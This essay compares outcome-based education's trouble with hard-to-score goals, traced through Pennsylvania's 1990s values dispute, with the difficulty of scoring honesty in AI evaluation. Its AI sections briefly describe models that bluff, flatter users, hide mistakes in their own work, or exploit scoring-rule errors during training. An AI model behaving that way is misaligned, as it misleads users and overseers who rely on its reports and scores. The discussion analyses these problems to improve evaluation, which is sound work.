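# Hard-to-score goals in outcome-based education and in AI evaluation

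## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Outcome-based education organises schools around stated results that every student must demonstrate. It grew quickly in North America in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its critics argued that schools would drop goals such as creativity, self-respect and responsibility, because nobody could observe or score them reliably. Companies that build AI models now face a related difficulty. They test each model on many scored tasks, but some of the qualities people most want from a model, such as honesty and good judgement, are hard to test this way.

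In 2010 the province of Ontario told its teachers to assess responsibility in every grade from 1 to 12. The Ontario Ministry of Education's policy document, *Growing Success*, lists three sample behaviours: the student fulfils commitments within the learning environment, hands in work by the agreed deadlines, and manages his or her own behaviour. The ministry meant these as guidance for teachers, who were free to look for other signs, and it wanted the rating kept apart from course grades as far as possible. But a busy teacher can check only the deadlines from a mark book. A student who hands in every assignment on time would do well on that measure even after letting a classmate take the blame for a window the student broke.

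Honesty in an AI model is also hard to score. Ordinarily, an honest speaker asserts only what he or she believes, does not mislead by leaving things out, and admits ignorance. A test could ask a few thousand factual questions with known answers and measure the share the model gets right, but that score mostly reflects how much the model knows. A well-informed model that bluffs can outscore a less informed one that admits what it doesn't know. Another test could ask each question twice, the second time with a user who insists on the wrong answer, and count how often the model gives in. This would detect sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, but it would miss a model that hides a mistake in its own work.

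Both examples show that some goals are hard to score. The claim at issue is that measured goals also crowd out unmeasured ones. Once people reward or compare schools or models by scores, the schools or models do worse on the unscored goals than they would have if nobody had scored anything. Economists derive this from a model of a worker who divides effort between tasks an employer can measure and tasks the employer cannot. A bad test of responsibility is not, by itself, evidence for the claim. Someone would have to show that scoring made schools do worse at teaching responsibility.

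### Outcome-based education

William Spady, the American sociologist who did most to promote outcome-based education, defined an outcome as "a culminating demonstration of learning" in *On Outcome-Based Education*, a 1992 interview published by ASCD, an American association of educators. He meant something students do at the end of their schooling, as opposed to the content they have been taught. In his encyclopedia entry *Outcome Based Education*, Spady explains that a school first decides what its leavers should be able to do, then derives the curriculum, teaching and assessment from that. The standard is fixed and the time students take to reach it varies, as with a pilot's licence, whereas ordinary schools fix the time and let achievement vary. Students get more than one chance to demonstrate the outcome, and the school expects all of them to reach it.

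Hard-to-score goals were part of outcome-based education from the start. Spady and Marshall (1991), in *Beyond Traditional Outcome-Based Education*, described districts that had asked what graduates should know, be able to do and "be like". These districts almost always included attitudes, motivation and relationships in their answers. Such goals are affective outcomes, meaning required results that concern attitudes, values or feelings. Most districts instead wrote objectives for their existing curriculum, which Spady and Marshall said was not outcome-based at all. ASCD's *Outcomes-Based Education Comes Under Attack* noted at the time that the two sides of the dispute also had no shared definition of outcome-based education or even of "outcomes". This makes it easy for Spady to blame any failure on a counterfeit version, so evidence about outcome-based education has to come from particular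 programmes and their actual lists of outcomes.

### How developers and evaluators test an AI model

The basic unit of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer, a program compares it with the stored answer, and evaluators treat the share of matches as a measure of the model's skill at multi-step reasoning.

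Most AI benchmarks score answers by comparing them with a stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading research conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Human ratings played some part in 13.0%, and 17.1% used a model grader, which is an AI model that scores another model's answers, often against a written rubric. The papers run only to 2024, and the share with model graders has probably risen since. Exact matching suits arithmetic but not a question like "was this a candid account of what went wrong?", which has no stored answer. A test of candour therefore usually needs a human or a model grader, and its worth depends on the rubric and the grader applying it.

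A developer runs many benchmarks on each model, together called the evaluation suite. When it releases the model, it reports results and its view of the risks in a document called a system card. Outside organisations also publish leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on some benchmark or by users' votes between pairs of answers. Somebody chooses what to include at each of these stages, and a property can be left out at any of them. A researcher may never write a test for it, the developer may not run the test, or the system card may not include the result.

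Developers can also use scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring rule resembles the benchmark's, training doesn't directly encourage anything the rule overlooks, and the model can learn to exploit the rule's mistakes.

### Three ways to lose a goal

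"Crowding out" covers several different events, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| | What happens | In a school | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody puts the goal on the list of things to assess | The report card has lines for reading and mathematics and none for creativity | The suite has tests of coding and medicine and none of whether the model admits ignorance |
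| Displacement | Effort moves from an unscored goal to a scored one | A teacher gives up class debates to rehearse for the reading test | A team spends months on a coding score and puts off its work on candour |
| Distortion | The goal stays on the list, but in practice people pursue whatever its test rewards | "Responsibility" comes to mean homework on time | "Honesty" comes to mean a high score on a trivia quiz |

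Omission can be harmless, as in the many schools that teach kindness but have never graded it. Displacement causes the harm the critics had in mind, and it is also the hardest to document because few institutions record what they stopped doing.

The test suite and the behaviour of the system under test can narrow separately. A reader can check the suite by counting the evaluations in system cards, but that count doesn't show whether behaviour has narrowed. A model might stay honest through years in which nobody tested honesty, or grow less honest under a suite full of honesty tests. To learn whether an unscored quality has declined, somebody has to measure it, preferably with an instrument that wasn't used to determine anyone's rewards.

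### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers on this subject usually reach for one of two "laws", and both are narrower than their reputation.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he presented his paper at a conference on monetary economics in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. Goodhart argued that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once the authorities use it to control events. He had central banks in mind. A bank notices that two financial quantities move together and tries to steer one by controlling the other. Lenders then invent new kinds of financial asset, and the two quantities stop moving together. Similarly, suppose wedding ring sales and births rise and fall together, and a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples will marry without rings,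 or not marry, and still have children.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Neither version covers goals that nobody measures. For example, the law would still hold if pupils' reading scores became unrelated to how well they read while their creativity flourished.

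The psychologist Donald Campbell came closer to the critics' worry in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion is the relevant one here. In one of his examples, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, which is a clear case of displacement. In another, a school programme in Texarkana paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to test items.

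Campbell hedged his claims more than the people who cite him do. He offered his laws "at least for the U.S. scene", called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, and did not claim that unscored goals disappear. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators where teachers were teaching normally, for general competence. He also did not think that counting corrupts by itself. He observed that people in Chicago trusted the census and distrusted the vote count, although the vote count had far more safeguards. He thought this was because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions. On his account, a benchmark should do little harm when researchers run it out of curiosity, and should start to cause problems when sales, release decisions or training come to depend on it.

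### Construct validity

A construct is the quality a test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct, and it is the concept needed to tell distortion from honest measurement. Bean and colleagues describe it in terms of evidence, as how far the score supports a claim about the construct. Only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

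Psychologists have long checked the validity of tests by comparing them with one another. Tests that measure the same quality should broadly agree, and they should agree less with tests of something else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how each benchmark ranked them. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. A telling case is BBQ, a set of short scenes about people from different social groups, with questions that invite stereotyped answers. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives results closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

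That looks like distortion, but it isn't proof. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, weak agreement between two tests can mean that one test is bad, or that their designers had different and equally defensible ideas of bias. Their result is also about what the score measures, and doesn't show that any model became more biased.

Validity also depends on how the score is used. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes using a benchmark to guide development from using it to certify that a system is ready. A benchmark can be valid for the first use but not the second. When researchers built fresh test sets for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems barely changed. An honesty benchmark might likewise show which of two models is more honest without establishing that either is honest.

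### What could turn out false

If measured goals crowd out unmeasured ones in AI, hard-to-score properties should disappear from evaluation suites or never be included. Counting the tests in those suites would check this prediction, which is false if developers keep adding tests of honesty and judgement as their other testing grows.

The claim could also mean that hard-to-score properties, such as honesty, decline in the models themselves. To check, someone would give older and newer models the same honesty test, one that no developer had trained towards, and see whether results fall as the scored abilities improve. Steady or rising results would count against the claim, although a defender could reply that honesty would have risen faster without the pressure to raise other scores. Answering that requires comparing models that differ only in what their training rewarded.

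The remaining possibility is that evaluations measure these properties only through poor substitutes, so honesty scores would rise without any change in honest conduct outside the test. This claim would be wrong if a good score predicted honest conduct in situations the test's author never thought of.

With all three available, a critic can allege omission if there is no honesty test and distortion if there is one, so no result ever counts against the claim. To avoid this, the critic has to say beforehand what a good enough test of honesty would look like.

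Even if goals do disappear, the cause may not be the one given so far, that they are hard to measure. They may disappear because powerful parties do not want them measured. Campbell also reported widespread resistance to evaluation among American administrators, who understood that they would be judged by their programmes' results. He warned that they had the means to sabotage a study if their careers were at stake. Similarly, parents might refuse to let a state grade their children's values however good the test was, and an AI company might prefer not to publish how often its model flatters customers who enjoy it.

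Ontario also shows that ease of measurement alone does not decide what goes into a mark. Since autumn 2026, attendance and participation have made up 15% of the final mark in grades 9 and 10 and 10% in grades 11 and 12, according to Sarnia News Today's *Local school boards bracing for new Ontario attendance policy* (2026). Lavoie (2026), in *Secondary students are now graded based on attendance*, reported that the change came through provincial legislation, which was in force by the start of October. Taking a register was no harder in 2010, but the government has since changed what it wants to count. Attendance is very different from responsibility, though, and an example that is easy to score is only weak evidence about goals that are hard to score.

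The most informative cases for telling whether goals are dropped because they are hard to score or because those in power don't want them are therefore goals that are easy to score but unwelcome to those in charge, and goals that are hard to score but that they badly want. Both causes can be present at once, since a goal that is hard to score is easier to drop without an argument. But they lead to different expectations about AI. If developers leave honesty out of a test suite because it is hard to score, they should include it once a better test exists. If the reason is that those in power don't want it tested, developers will leave the better test unused until someone with power over them insists on it.

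## Why did critics say that outcome-based education would lose creativity and responsibility?

Wikipedia's article on outcome-based education includes the objection that nobody can properly measure whether a student has become creative, responsible or respectful. Its source is Tam (2014), *Outcomes-based approach to quality assessment and curriculum improvement in higher education*, which reviewed other scholars' writing about stated outcomes in universities and collected no new data. On this point Tam relied on a 1994 paper by Richard Bagnall, subtitled "a cautionary critique", in a journal of lifelong education. She presents Bagnall's paper as a philosophical analysis and reports no observations of students or teachers from it. She writes only that an outcomes-based approach "may" work against creativity and individuality.

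The claim therefore comes from reasoning about what institutions would probably do, and that reasoning was mostly about universities and adult education. This is weaker support than a reader of the encyclopedia would expect, though a good argument can still show where to look for damage. Some steps of this argument are matters of logic, but others are predictions that only evidence can settle.

### The argument in steps

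According to Tam, a usable outcome must be possible to specify clearly, observe reliably and express as a number, and it must stay much the same throughout the course. "Solves linear equations" meets all four conditions. Tam accepts that many worthwhile goals do too, and that they lose nothing by it. Her exceptions are creativity, intellectual virtues, respect for self and others, responsibility and self-sufficiency.

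With Bagnall's analysis added, the argument runs as follows:

1. A school organised around outcomes can use only goals that meet the four conditions.
2. Creativity, responsibility and similar goals do not meet them.
3. The school will therefore drop these goals, or rewrite them as behaviours that do meet the conditions.
4. The rewritten goal is not the goal people wanted.
5. Teachers will spend their time on the listed goals at the expense of the rest.

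The claim about teachers' time comes from Bagnall's account of efficiency. As Tam reports it, a school that wants to be as efficient as possible directs all its activity towards the specified ends and minimizes everything else. Its managers judge success by the ratio of how far students attained those ends to all the time, materials and other activities given up. In principle, this ratio gives unlisted goals some protection, because a cancelled debating club counts among the activities given up. But somebody has to decide what the club was worth, which is hard if nobody has measured what it did for its members. If the managers value it at zero, cancelling it doesn't lower the school's measured efficiency.

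### Where the four conditions came from

The demand for observable goals is older than outcome-based education. In the 1930s Ralph Tyler, then a university examiner in the United States, argued that nobody could write a valid examination until teachers had said how their teaching was meant to change students. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a classification of intellectual goals in 1956 and a companion volume on feelings and attitudes in 1964. Between the two, Robert Mager wrote a short, influential handbook on writing behavioural objectives, which are teaching goals stated as something an observer can see the student do.

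In *Educational Objectives*, Madaus (1967) explained the method to teachers and gave a good example, borrowed from Mager, of why they might want it. The stated aim of one technical course was for students to be able to operate and maintain an electronic system. In class, the instructor named a faulty part and asked what symptoms it would cause, but in the final examination and on the job, students had to find the fault from its symptoms. The word "maintain" was too vague for anyone to notice that the instructor was drilling students in the reverse of the skill they needed.

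Madaus thought "responsible citizenship" had the same defect, only worse. He called it commendable as a long-range goal but too vague to help a teacher choose materials or build a test. He advised teachers to replace verbs such as "understands", "appreciates" and "respects" with verbs for behaviour they could observe. His examples included matching dates with battles, volunteering answers, and borrowing library books about the American Civil War. Borrowing the books was presumably meant to show an interest in the war. It is easy to count, but a pupil can borrow a book without reading it.

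Madaus wrote that a well-written objective guarantees only that observers can agree on whether the student has met it, and that whether it is worth meeting is a value judgement. He expected the school's broad, long-range goals to guide that judgement. So at least one advocate of behavioural objectives kept broad goals such as "responsible citizenship" as the standard for choosing specific objectives.

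### Dunne on the detached observer

Joseph Dunne, an Irish philosopher of education, doubted that goals could survive translation into behavioural objectives. In *Teaching and the Limits of Technique* (1988), he closely read the main American textbooks on such objectives and identified their unstated assumptions. His evidence comes from what advocates wrote, and he did not study classrooms that used their methods.

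Dunne begins with the rule that teachers must either put every objective into observable terms or drop it. He points out that anyone who accepts this rule also accepts that everything valuable can be put into those terms, so whatever a teacher has to drop was worthless anyway. The advocates took this for granted and never argued for it. They had adopted a method in which only outward performance counted, though they did not deny that pupils have inner lives.

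Dunne then asks who is supposed to do the observing. Bloom and colleagues wanted a description so exact that every reader would agree on whether a given student had met the objective. Other textbook writers said that "another person" should be able to check. Dunne calls this person the detached observer, somebody who knows nothing about the class, the teacher or the pupil. To satisfy the detached observer, a teacher has to remove from the objective anything that depends on knowing the situation.

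A checklist that a stranger can apply leaves out very little when it scores arithmetic but a lot when it scores responsibility, because whether an act is responsible often depends on facts a stranger doesn't have. Suppose a boy arrives late every morning because he takes his younger sister to nursery. His teacher may think he is the most responsible child in the room, while an observer with a checklist will mark him down for punctuality. Two such observers would give him the same score, but the checklist would still have poor construct validity, meaning that it would be a poor measure of responsibility.

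Dunne identifies another assumption behind the textbooks' advice to break a large performance into small behaviours and teach them in sequence. The advice makes sense only if the small behaviours eventually add up to things like rigour, judgement and the habit of inquiry, or if those words refer to nothing beyond the listed behaviours. A trainee nurse, for example, might be able to state the rule for giving a drug, name its exceptions and list the consequences of an overdose, each when asked. Good judgement also includes noticing, without being asked, that the patient in the bed is one of the exceptions. Learning the listed behaviours might eventually produce that ability, or it might not. Dunne says he finds the assumption that they add up problematic, but he declines to reopen the philosophical dispute about it, so he does not refute the assumption that bears most directly on judgement.

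Dunne examines standards more thoroughly. Popham, whose reply to the critics comes below, offered a model objective in which at least 90% of a class would answer at least 80% of the multiplication problems correctly. Dunne asks why the figure should be 80%, and finds in Popham's textbook only the hope that teachers will reach a defensible figure with time. If only a tenth of the class succeeds, the objective may have been too hard, the teaching may have been poor, or something may have distracted the children that day. The teacher cannot tell which from the score, and so has to use the kind of informed judgement that exact objectives were supposed to make unnecessary.

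Dunne also noticed that objectives of this kind are closed, meaning that they fix what will count as success before the student starts. In one of Mager's examples, the student must write a musical composition of at least sixteen bars and twenty-four notes, with a single tonal base within four bars, and apply at least three rules of good composition. A student could meet all of these requirements with a dull piece, and a teacher who wanted to follow up a student's unexpected idea would have to abandon the objective.

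### Goals that nobody can state in advance

Elliot Eisner, an American scholar of art education and curriculum, proposed a separate category, expressive activities, for work of that kind. *The Zoo Trip* (Poetter, 2006) distinguishes these activities from two kinds of objective. With a behavioural objective, the teacher decides beforehand what students will know or do. With a problem-solving objective, the teacher sets the problem and students find their own way to an answer. A class does an expressive activity because something worthwhile will probably come of it, and teacher and students work out afterwards what it was.

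Poetter illustrates this with an invented family outing. A father announces that a trip to the zoo will be about carnivores and hands out worksheets in the car. His six-year-old son wants to see the newborn elephant, which doesn't fit the lesson because it is a herbivore. The boy scores zero out of five and cries. The story shows how an objective can turn a child's curiosity into a distraction, but Poetter tells it to trainee and practising teachers as a deliberate exaggeration, and it is not evidence that schools behave like this.

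In 2008 Peter Ewell, an American assessment specialist, made a related point about universities under the name "serendipity". According to Tam, he argued that people who set outcomes in advance assume they already know every valuable way a student might come to understand a subject. That assumption is least plausible in advanced study and in fields such as the fine arts. Ewell also worried about "fractionation", meaning that assessors who score separate pieces of skill can miss the integrated ability that makes someone an expert. This resembles Dunne's worry about judgement. Ewell listed serendipity and fractionation as drawbacks of outcomes, alongside benefits such as clarity and easier transfer of credit between institutions.

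The psychologist Arthur Combs went further and argued that the problem was one of logic. In a debate at ASCD's 1977 conference, published as *Behaviorism and Humanism* (Combs, Popham and Hosford, 1977), he said that creativity and intelligence would no longer be creative or intelligent if anyone could define them as precise behaviours. He is right that nobody can describe a truly original answer before a student produces it, but people often recognise one afterwards. Architecture juries, for example, choose between buildings that nobody could have specified when the competition opened. Combs's argument therefore rules out a checklist of creative products but not expert judgement of finished work. Experiments can test whether the judges would agree with one another well enough.

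Combs, like Ewell, wanted to keep behavioural objectives for the things they suit, such as reading, arithmetic and laboratory procedure. He complained that schools, in a rush to be accountable, had begun to use them for almost everything.

### Popham's reply

W. James Popham, of the University of California, Los Angeles, was among the most prolific advocates of behavioural objectives. In a 1968 paper, *Probing the Validity of Arguments against Behavioral Goals*, he listed and answered arguments against them, including the complaint that trivial behaviours are the easiest to specify and so tend to displace important ones. He also addressed this complaint in his half of the debate that Combs and colleagues printed.

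He conceded that most early objectives, including those in Mager's handbook, had been clear but trivial, and that many teachers had then written worse ones. He attributed this to inexperience and thought clarity was the remedy, because a trivial goal is easy to spot when it is written plainly. If a teacher promises to help students achieve their full human potential, parents can't tell whether the teacher has anything more in mind than a term of worksheets.

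Popham then attacked the critics' own position, arguing that a teacher whose aims are undetectable can never fail. If the results are invisible, or will show only decades later, nobody can tell good teaching from bad, so nobody can copy the good or stop the bad. He compared this to letting doctors practise without checking what happens to their patients. He added that some teachers who spoke warmly of children's growth were imposing their own values on the children, and that nobody could find this out without evidence from the children's behaviour.

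The claim that measurement drives out responsibility assumes that schools were teaching responsibility before measurement began. This is a serious problem for the claim, because if nobody had checked, perhaps schools weren't teaching it, and the new list of outcomes only revealed that.

Popham also argued that attitudes can be observed. If a child keeps choosing mathematical activities during free study time, it is reasonable to infer that the child likes mathematics. He granted that students learn some worthwhile things that nobody can measure, but he held that most of what they learn will show in their behaviour and that educators should look for better signs of it.

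The free-time example is good, but it also shows where Popham's reply is weakest. The child's choice is informative because nothing depends on it. If a teacher's rating rises when more children pick up the mathematics puzzles, the teacher has a reason to put the puzzles by the door and the comics in a cupboard. Popham wanted evidence partly to judge teachers, the kind of use Campbell had warned about the year before.

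### Which steps need evidence

Reformers did not have to limit schools to goals that meet all four conditions. In Spady's own example of the pilot's licence, an examiner can pass or fail the candidate without expressing airmanship as a number. The demand for numbers comes mainly from people who want to compare or reward schools.

Whether certain goals fail the conditions is partly a question of fact, and the answer can change as tests improve. In *Learning outcomes and critical thinking*, Erikson and Erikson (2019) examine what happens when universities list critical thinking as an intended outcome. They acknowledge that tests of critical thinking skills already exist, but they argue that the disposition to use those skills unprompted, in private life and long after graduation, is hard to assess. They add that few teachers would fail a student for not thinking critically at home, even if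 they had a sound way to measure it. A better test would therefore not put this goal on the list, because assessing it would still be an intrusion.

Erikson and Erikson also describe how the goal can become narrower even when a course lists it. If students must be able to "criticise" a theory, they can do so by repeating objections from the textbook or agreeing with the lecturer's. A student who rejects the lecturer's criticism may be thinking harder but get less credit. And because the list tells students what they need to pass, some will do no more than that. These effects are plausible, but the paper is a conceptual analysis and has no data on how often they occur.

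The prediction that schools will drop whatever they cannot specify does not follow logically, because a school can keep an unassessed goal, as Madaus proposed, and an evaluator can look for effects that nobody listed. Madaus described a science project in Illinois whose staff watched lessons to find changes in pupils that they had not predicted. Marvin Alkin, who directed a centre for the study of evaluation in Los Angeles, made the same point at a 1969 testing conference with a joke about a school that teaches self-defence through a course in making shotguns. The students master the work, but the evaluator also reports holes in the walls and worse relations with teachers.

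The most important prediction was that teachers would shift their effort towards listed goals, but the theorists had little evidence about it. In the same talk, published in Educational Testing Service's *Developments and Assessments in Educational Centers and Laboratories* (1969), Alkin said there was little research showing whether evaluation by behavioural objectives made any difference. Fifty years later, Erikson and Erikson still found a surprising lack of studies on how teachers and students interpret the outcomes set for them. They cite findings that written outcomes may influence teaching and assessment less than official policies suggest. If so, the lists did less harm than critics feared and less good than advocates hoped. Teachers may ignore a list if nobody rewards them for following it, so research on tests with rewards attached is more informative than research on outcome statements.

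Some critics made clear that they were warning of a danger, not reporting a finding. In *Policing the subject*, Avis (2000) presents a worst-case scenario in which managers use learning outcomes to narrow creative and critical work in colleges. Later writers who cite such papers as evidence of an actual loss claim more than the papers support.

One complaint from the American dispute counts against this argument. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, complained that the reformers' outcomes were vague, paid little attention to academic content and dealt largely with attitudes and feelings. The vagueness is consistent with Tam's point that such goals are hard to specify. But if the center's description is accurate, reformers had included hard-to-score goals in their lists of outcomes, as Pennsylvania did. The loudest opposition came from people who wanted those goals removed.

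## What happened when Pennsylvania tried to require and measure values?

Pennsylvania tried twice to hold its schools accountable for students' attitudes. The first attempt was a statewide questionnaire that began in 1970. The second was a list of outcomes that every student would have to demonstrate to graduate from high school. This list set off one of the earliest and most bitter American fights over outcome-based education. Both times, the state gave up assessing some of the attitudes after people protested.

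### The Educational Quality Assessment

In 1963 the state legislature ordered the State Board of Education to find an objective way to measure how well public schools were doing. The board first had to say what schools were for, and in 1965 it adopted ten goals. According to ASCD's article on the values dispute, the goals included an understanding of oneself and one's worth as a member of society, an appreciation of people from other social and ethnic groups, and the habits and attitudes of responsible citizenship. Tam later named much the same qualities as ones that outcomes could not capture.

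The state's education department then built a test of them, the Educational Quality Assessment. *Getting Inside the EQA Inventory* (Russell, 1974) described the version for eighth-grade pupils. Over five years the department tried out 45 instruments containing more than 2,000 items. The finished test had scales for basic skills, social and health habits, feelings toward oneself and others, the value pupils placed on learning, their interest in creative activities, and how they coped with freedom. 253,226 pupils in 240 schools took it.

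Scoring an attitude requires deciding which answer is good. J. Robert Coldiron, who ran the assessment from day to day, later explained his staff's approach in a letter to *Education Week*, an American newspaper for educators. The paper printed it with a letter from the assessment's best-known opponent, Hoge (1993). Coldiron wrote that the scoring rewarded conformity to the US Constitution, the laws of Pennsylvania and the ideals of most Pennsylvanians. He added that some other states had similar goals but tested only the academic ones, whereas Pennsylvania's board "insisted that data be produced on all goals". The board got these data, even for the goals that were hard to score.

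The scores may not have been accurate, since a pupil who says he would return a lost wallet might still keep one. But the department erased names before scoring and reported results only for whole schools, so pupils had little reason to lie. A school average can also be informative when individual pupils' scores are too unreliable to use. The assessment therefore shows that a state could produce attitude scores for schools, but not that anyone could certify a particular seventeen-year-old as tolerant, which is closer to what the state proposed in 1991.

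One critic suggested that schools with low attitude scores had taken time from basic courses to raise those scores. Critics of measurement usually worry that time will shift in the other direction. Coldiron, who was defending his own programme, replied that his follow-up studies had found no sign of this diversion from basic courses.

In the late 1970s the department responded to opposition by changing the assessment, including dropping tolerance from it. ASCD's *Pennsylvania's Battle for Student Learning Outcomes* (1994) says the whole programme ended in the 1970s, but Coldiron wrote that it continued until 1988. He is more likely to be right, and the earlier date may refer to the cuts. The goals themselves survived. By 1982 there were twelve, still including self-esteem, understanding others and citizenship, according to Stein's *Pennsylvania Unit Drops Revisions Of Curriculum* (1982).

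### The outcomes of 1991

The board's next reform replaced required hours of class time with outcomes. In June 1991 committees of teachers, administrators and university staff suggested about 425. The draft that the state published that November had more outcomes. In his 1994 essay *Outcome-Based Education: Has It Become More Affliction Than Cure?*, Bruno Manno, a conservative critic and former assistant secretary in the US Department of Education, counted 575 in the draft, 127 for graduation and 448 for earlier grades.

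Many of the outcomes were ordinary school subjects, such as measuring angles or understanding the principles of the Declaration of Independence, but others were not. Under the "Self Worth" goal in the text that the Mackinac Center reprinted, all students would "exhibit self-esteem" and "act through a desire to succeed rather than a fear of failure". A student who did excellent work out of fear of failing would not have met this goal.

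Outcome 6, "Appreciating and Understanding Others", caused the most trouble. In the version ASCD printed, students would explore the similarities and differences among cultures, relate the history and nature of prejudice to current issues, develop skills for settling conflicts, and work effectively with others while showing "respect for the dignity, worth, contributions, and equal rights of each person". A teacher could assess the part about prejudice by marking a history essay, but to assess the part about respect, somebody would have to watch how a student treats people and decide whether it was good enough.

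The board deliberately left the outcomes vague so that local people would have control over values. Each district was to write its own version with its community and choose how to measure it. As a result, when parents asked how the schools would test their children, the state had no test to show them.

### What the opponents asked

*Rebel Mom* (Harp, 1993) profiled Peg Luksik, a former second-grade teacher who led much of the opposition at about a hundred town meetings. Luksik thought the state was taking over the work of parents. Nancy Staible headed the state branch of Citizens for Excellence in Education, a national evangelical Christian group. She objected that the state would now dictate what children must "know, do, and be like". Spady and Marshall had used almost the same words to describe what good districts did.

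Hoge set out the opponents' questions in her letter. How would a school measure honesty or integrity, by watching the child or with a written test? How much self-esteem was too little to graduate, or too much? Who would set the standard, and who would win if the parents disagreed with it? What would the school do to a child who fell short?

Her first two questions are about measurement and the rest are about authority. A perfect test of integrity would settle the first two but make the rest more urgent, because a school could then identify which children needed to change. One parent, writing to a Pittsburgh newspaper, rejected the idea that families were failing to teach values: "Parents are just not teaching your values." Citizens for Excellence in Education took "others" in Outcome 6 to include homosexuals, and objected especially to the word "tolerance". State educators had meant tolerance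 of differences, and ASCD's article on the values dispute criticized opponents for missing the distinction between teaching tolerance and teaching approval.

According to Harp, opponents also made a strategy of pointedly asking the state how it planned to measure its own outcomes and what it would do about students who failed. These were fair questions, whoever asked them, and they were effective because officials could not answer them.

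Rothman (1992), in *Pa. Board Delays Vote on 'Learning Outcomes' Plan*, reported that Ronald Cowell, a Democratic legislator on the state board who supported the reform, also objected that many outcomes were too vague and that some, including "work effectively with others", could not be measured. Robert Feir, the board's executive director, who had to defend the list, replied that the more the board broke broad statements down into particular skills, the narrower the curriculum would become. Dunne had made much the same argument about behavioural objectives.

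### What the board removed, and when

Published accounts of the final months seem to contradict one another. According to ASCD's article on the values dispute, the package failed in January 1993 because of Outcome 6, but Rothman (1993), in *Amid Controversy, Pa. Board Adopts 'Learner Outcomes'*, reported that the board adopted it that month. Putting the events in order resolves most of the disagreement.

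Governor Robert Casey, a Democrat who supported the reform, asked the board in November 1992 to postpone its vote. On the eve of the January vote, he asked the board to delete nine outcomes on appreciating others, family and community living, and health. It dropped only two of the nine, one about using community health resources and one about understanding families, and adopted the remaining 55 outcomes. In his annual address later that month, Casey asked legislators to approve only the basic academic outcomes that were "readily measurable" (Donnelly, 1993, *Casey Seeks Legislative Changes in Pa. Learning Goals*). In February the state House of Representatives voted 139 to 61 to nullify the plan, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

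The larger cuts came after that. Legislative leaders and state officials negotiated a version without Outcome 6, and an independent commission that reviews state regulations let it through in May. It became law in June. Rothman was therefore right that the board resisted the governor in January, and ASCD was right that Outcome 6 was dropped before passage. ASCD's "failed to pass" probably refers to the opposition to the package after the board adopted it.

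| Date | Number of outcomes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | About 425 | Committees' suggestions |
| November 1991 | 575 | First published draft, covering all grades |
| September 1992 | About 50 | Proposal before the board when it postponed its vote |
| November 1992 | 57 | The board's revised list |
| January 1993 | 55 | List adopted by the board |
| June 1993 | 53 | Final regulations |

Two details still do not fit. ASCD's article on the values dispute dates the public release of the list of 57 to 1991, but the published draft was then ten times as long. Removing a four-part outcome from a list of 55 should leave 51, so the negotiators probably added or rearranged something as well.

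The final version also removed the words "attitudes and behavior" throughout. Manno reports that it kept self-worth, ethical judgment, and "honesty, responsibility, and tolerance" as common goals, which the state would not test. It also kept "responsible, involved citizens" and "high academic achievers" in a separate list of traits that schools should encourage, although academic achievement is what schools find easiest to measure.

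The compromise did not last either. In 1995 a new Republican governor, Tom Ridge, called the graduation requirements too vague and asked to make them voluntary (Lindsay, 1995, *Ridge Seeks To Make O.B.E. Targets Voluntary*). A year later, as legislators debated new academic standards, Diegmueller (1996) recalled in *Pa. Panel Revisits OBE Issue in Approving Standards Bill* that critics had said the old outcomes smuggled in liberal values, and that some had also called them vague.

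### Western Australia and South Africa

Outcome-based education also ran into trouble in Western Australia, with much less argument about whose values the state was imposing. The state made an outcomes-based curriculum framework compulsory in 1999. When the government moved to replace conventional examinations with outcomes-based assessment, a science teacher, Marko Vojkovic, founded a lobby group called People Lobbying Against Teaching Outcomes in 2004. Its members complained that teachers couldn't tell from the outcomes what to teach or how to mark it consistently. After a parliamentary inquiry and a long newspaper campaign, the state abandoned the approach in 2008, and its education minister dismissed it as a 1990s fad for doing without a syllabus.

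South Africa introduced outcome-based education after apartheid through Curriculum 2005, which had 66 "specific outcomes" in addition to broader ones. Teachers found the design and its jargon hard to follow. A government review in 2000 recommended simplifying it, and in 2010 the government announced a return to detailed syllabuses. The new curriculum still lists critical and creative thinking and working effectively with others among its general aims.

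Both cases show that a long or vague list of outcomes can by itself make a reform fail. The outcomes were vague even in physics and mathematics, which schools had tested for generations, so the problem was how officials had written them. The two retreats are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can measure creativity.

### Hard to measure, or unwelcome?

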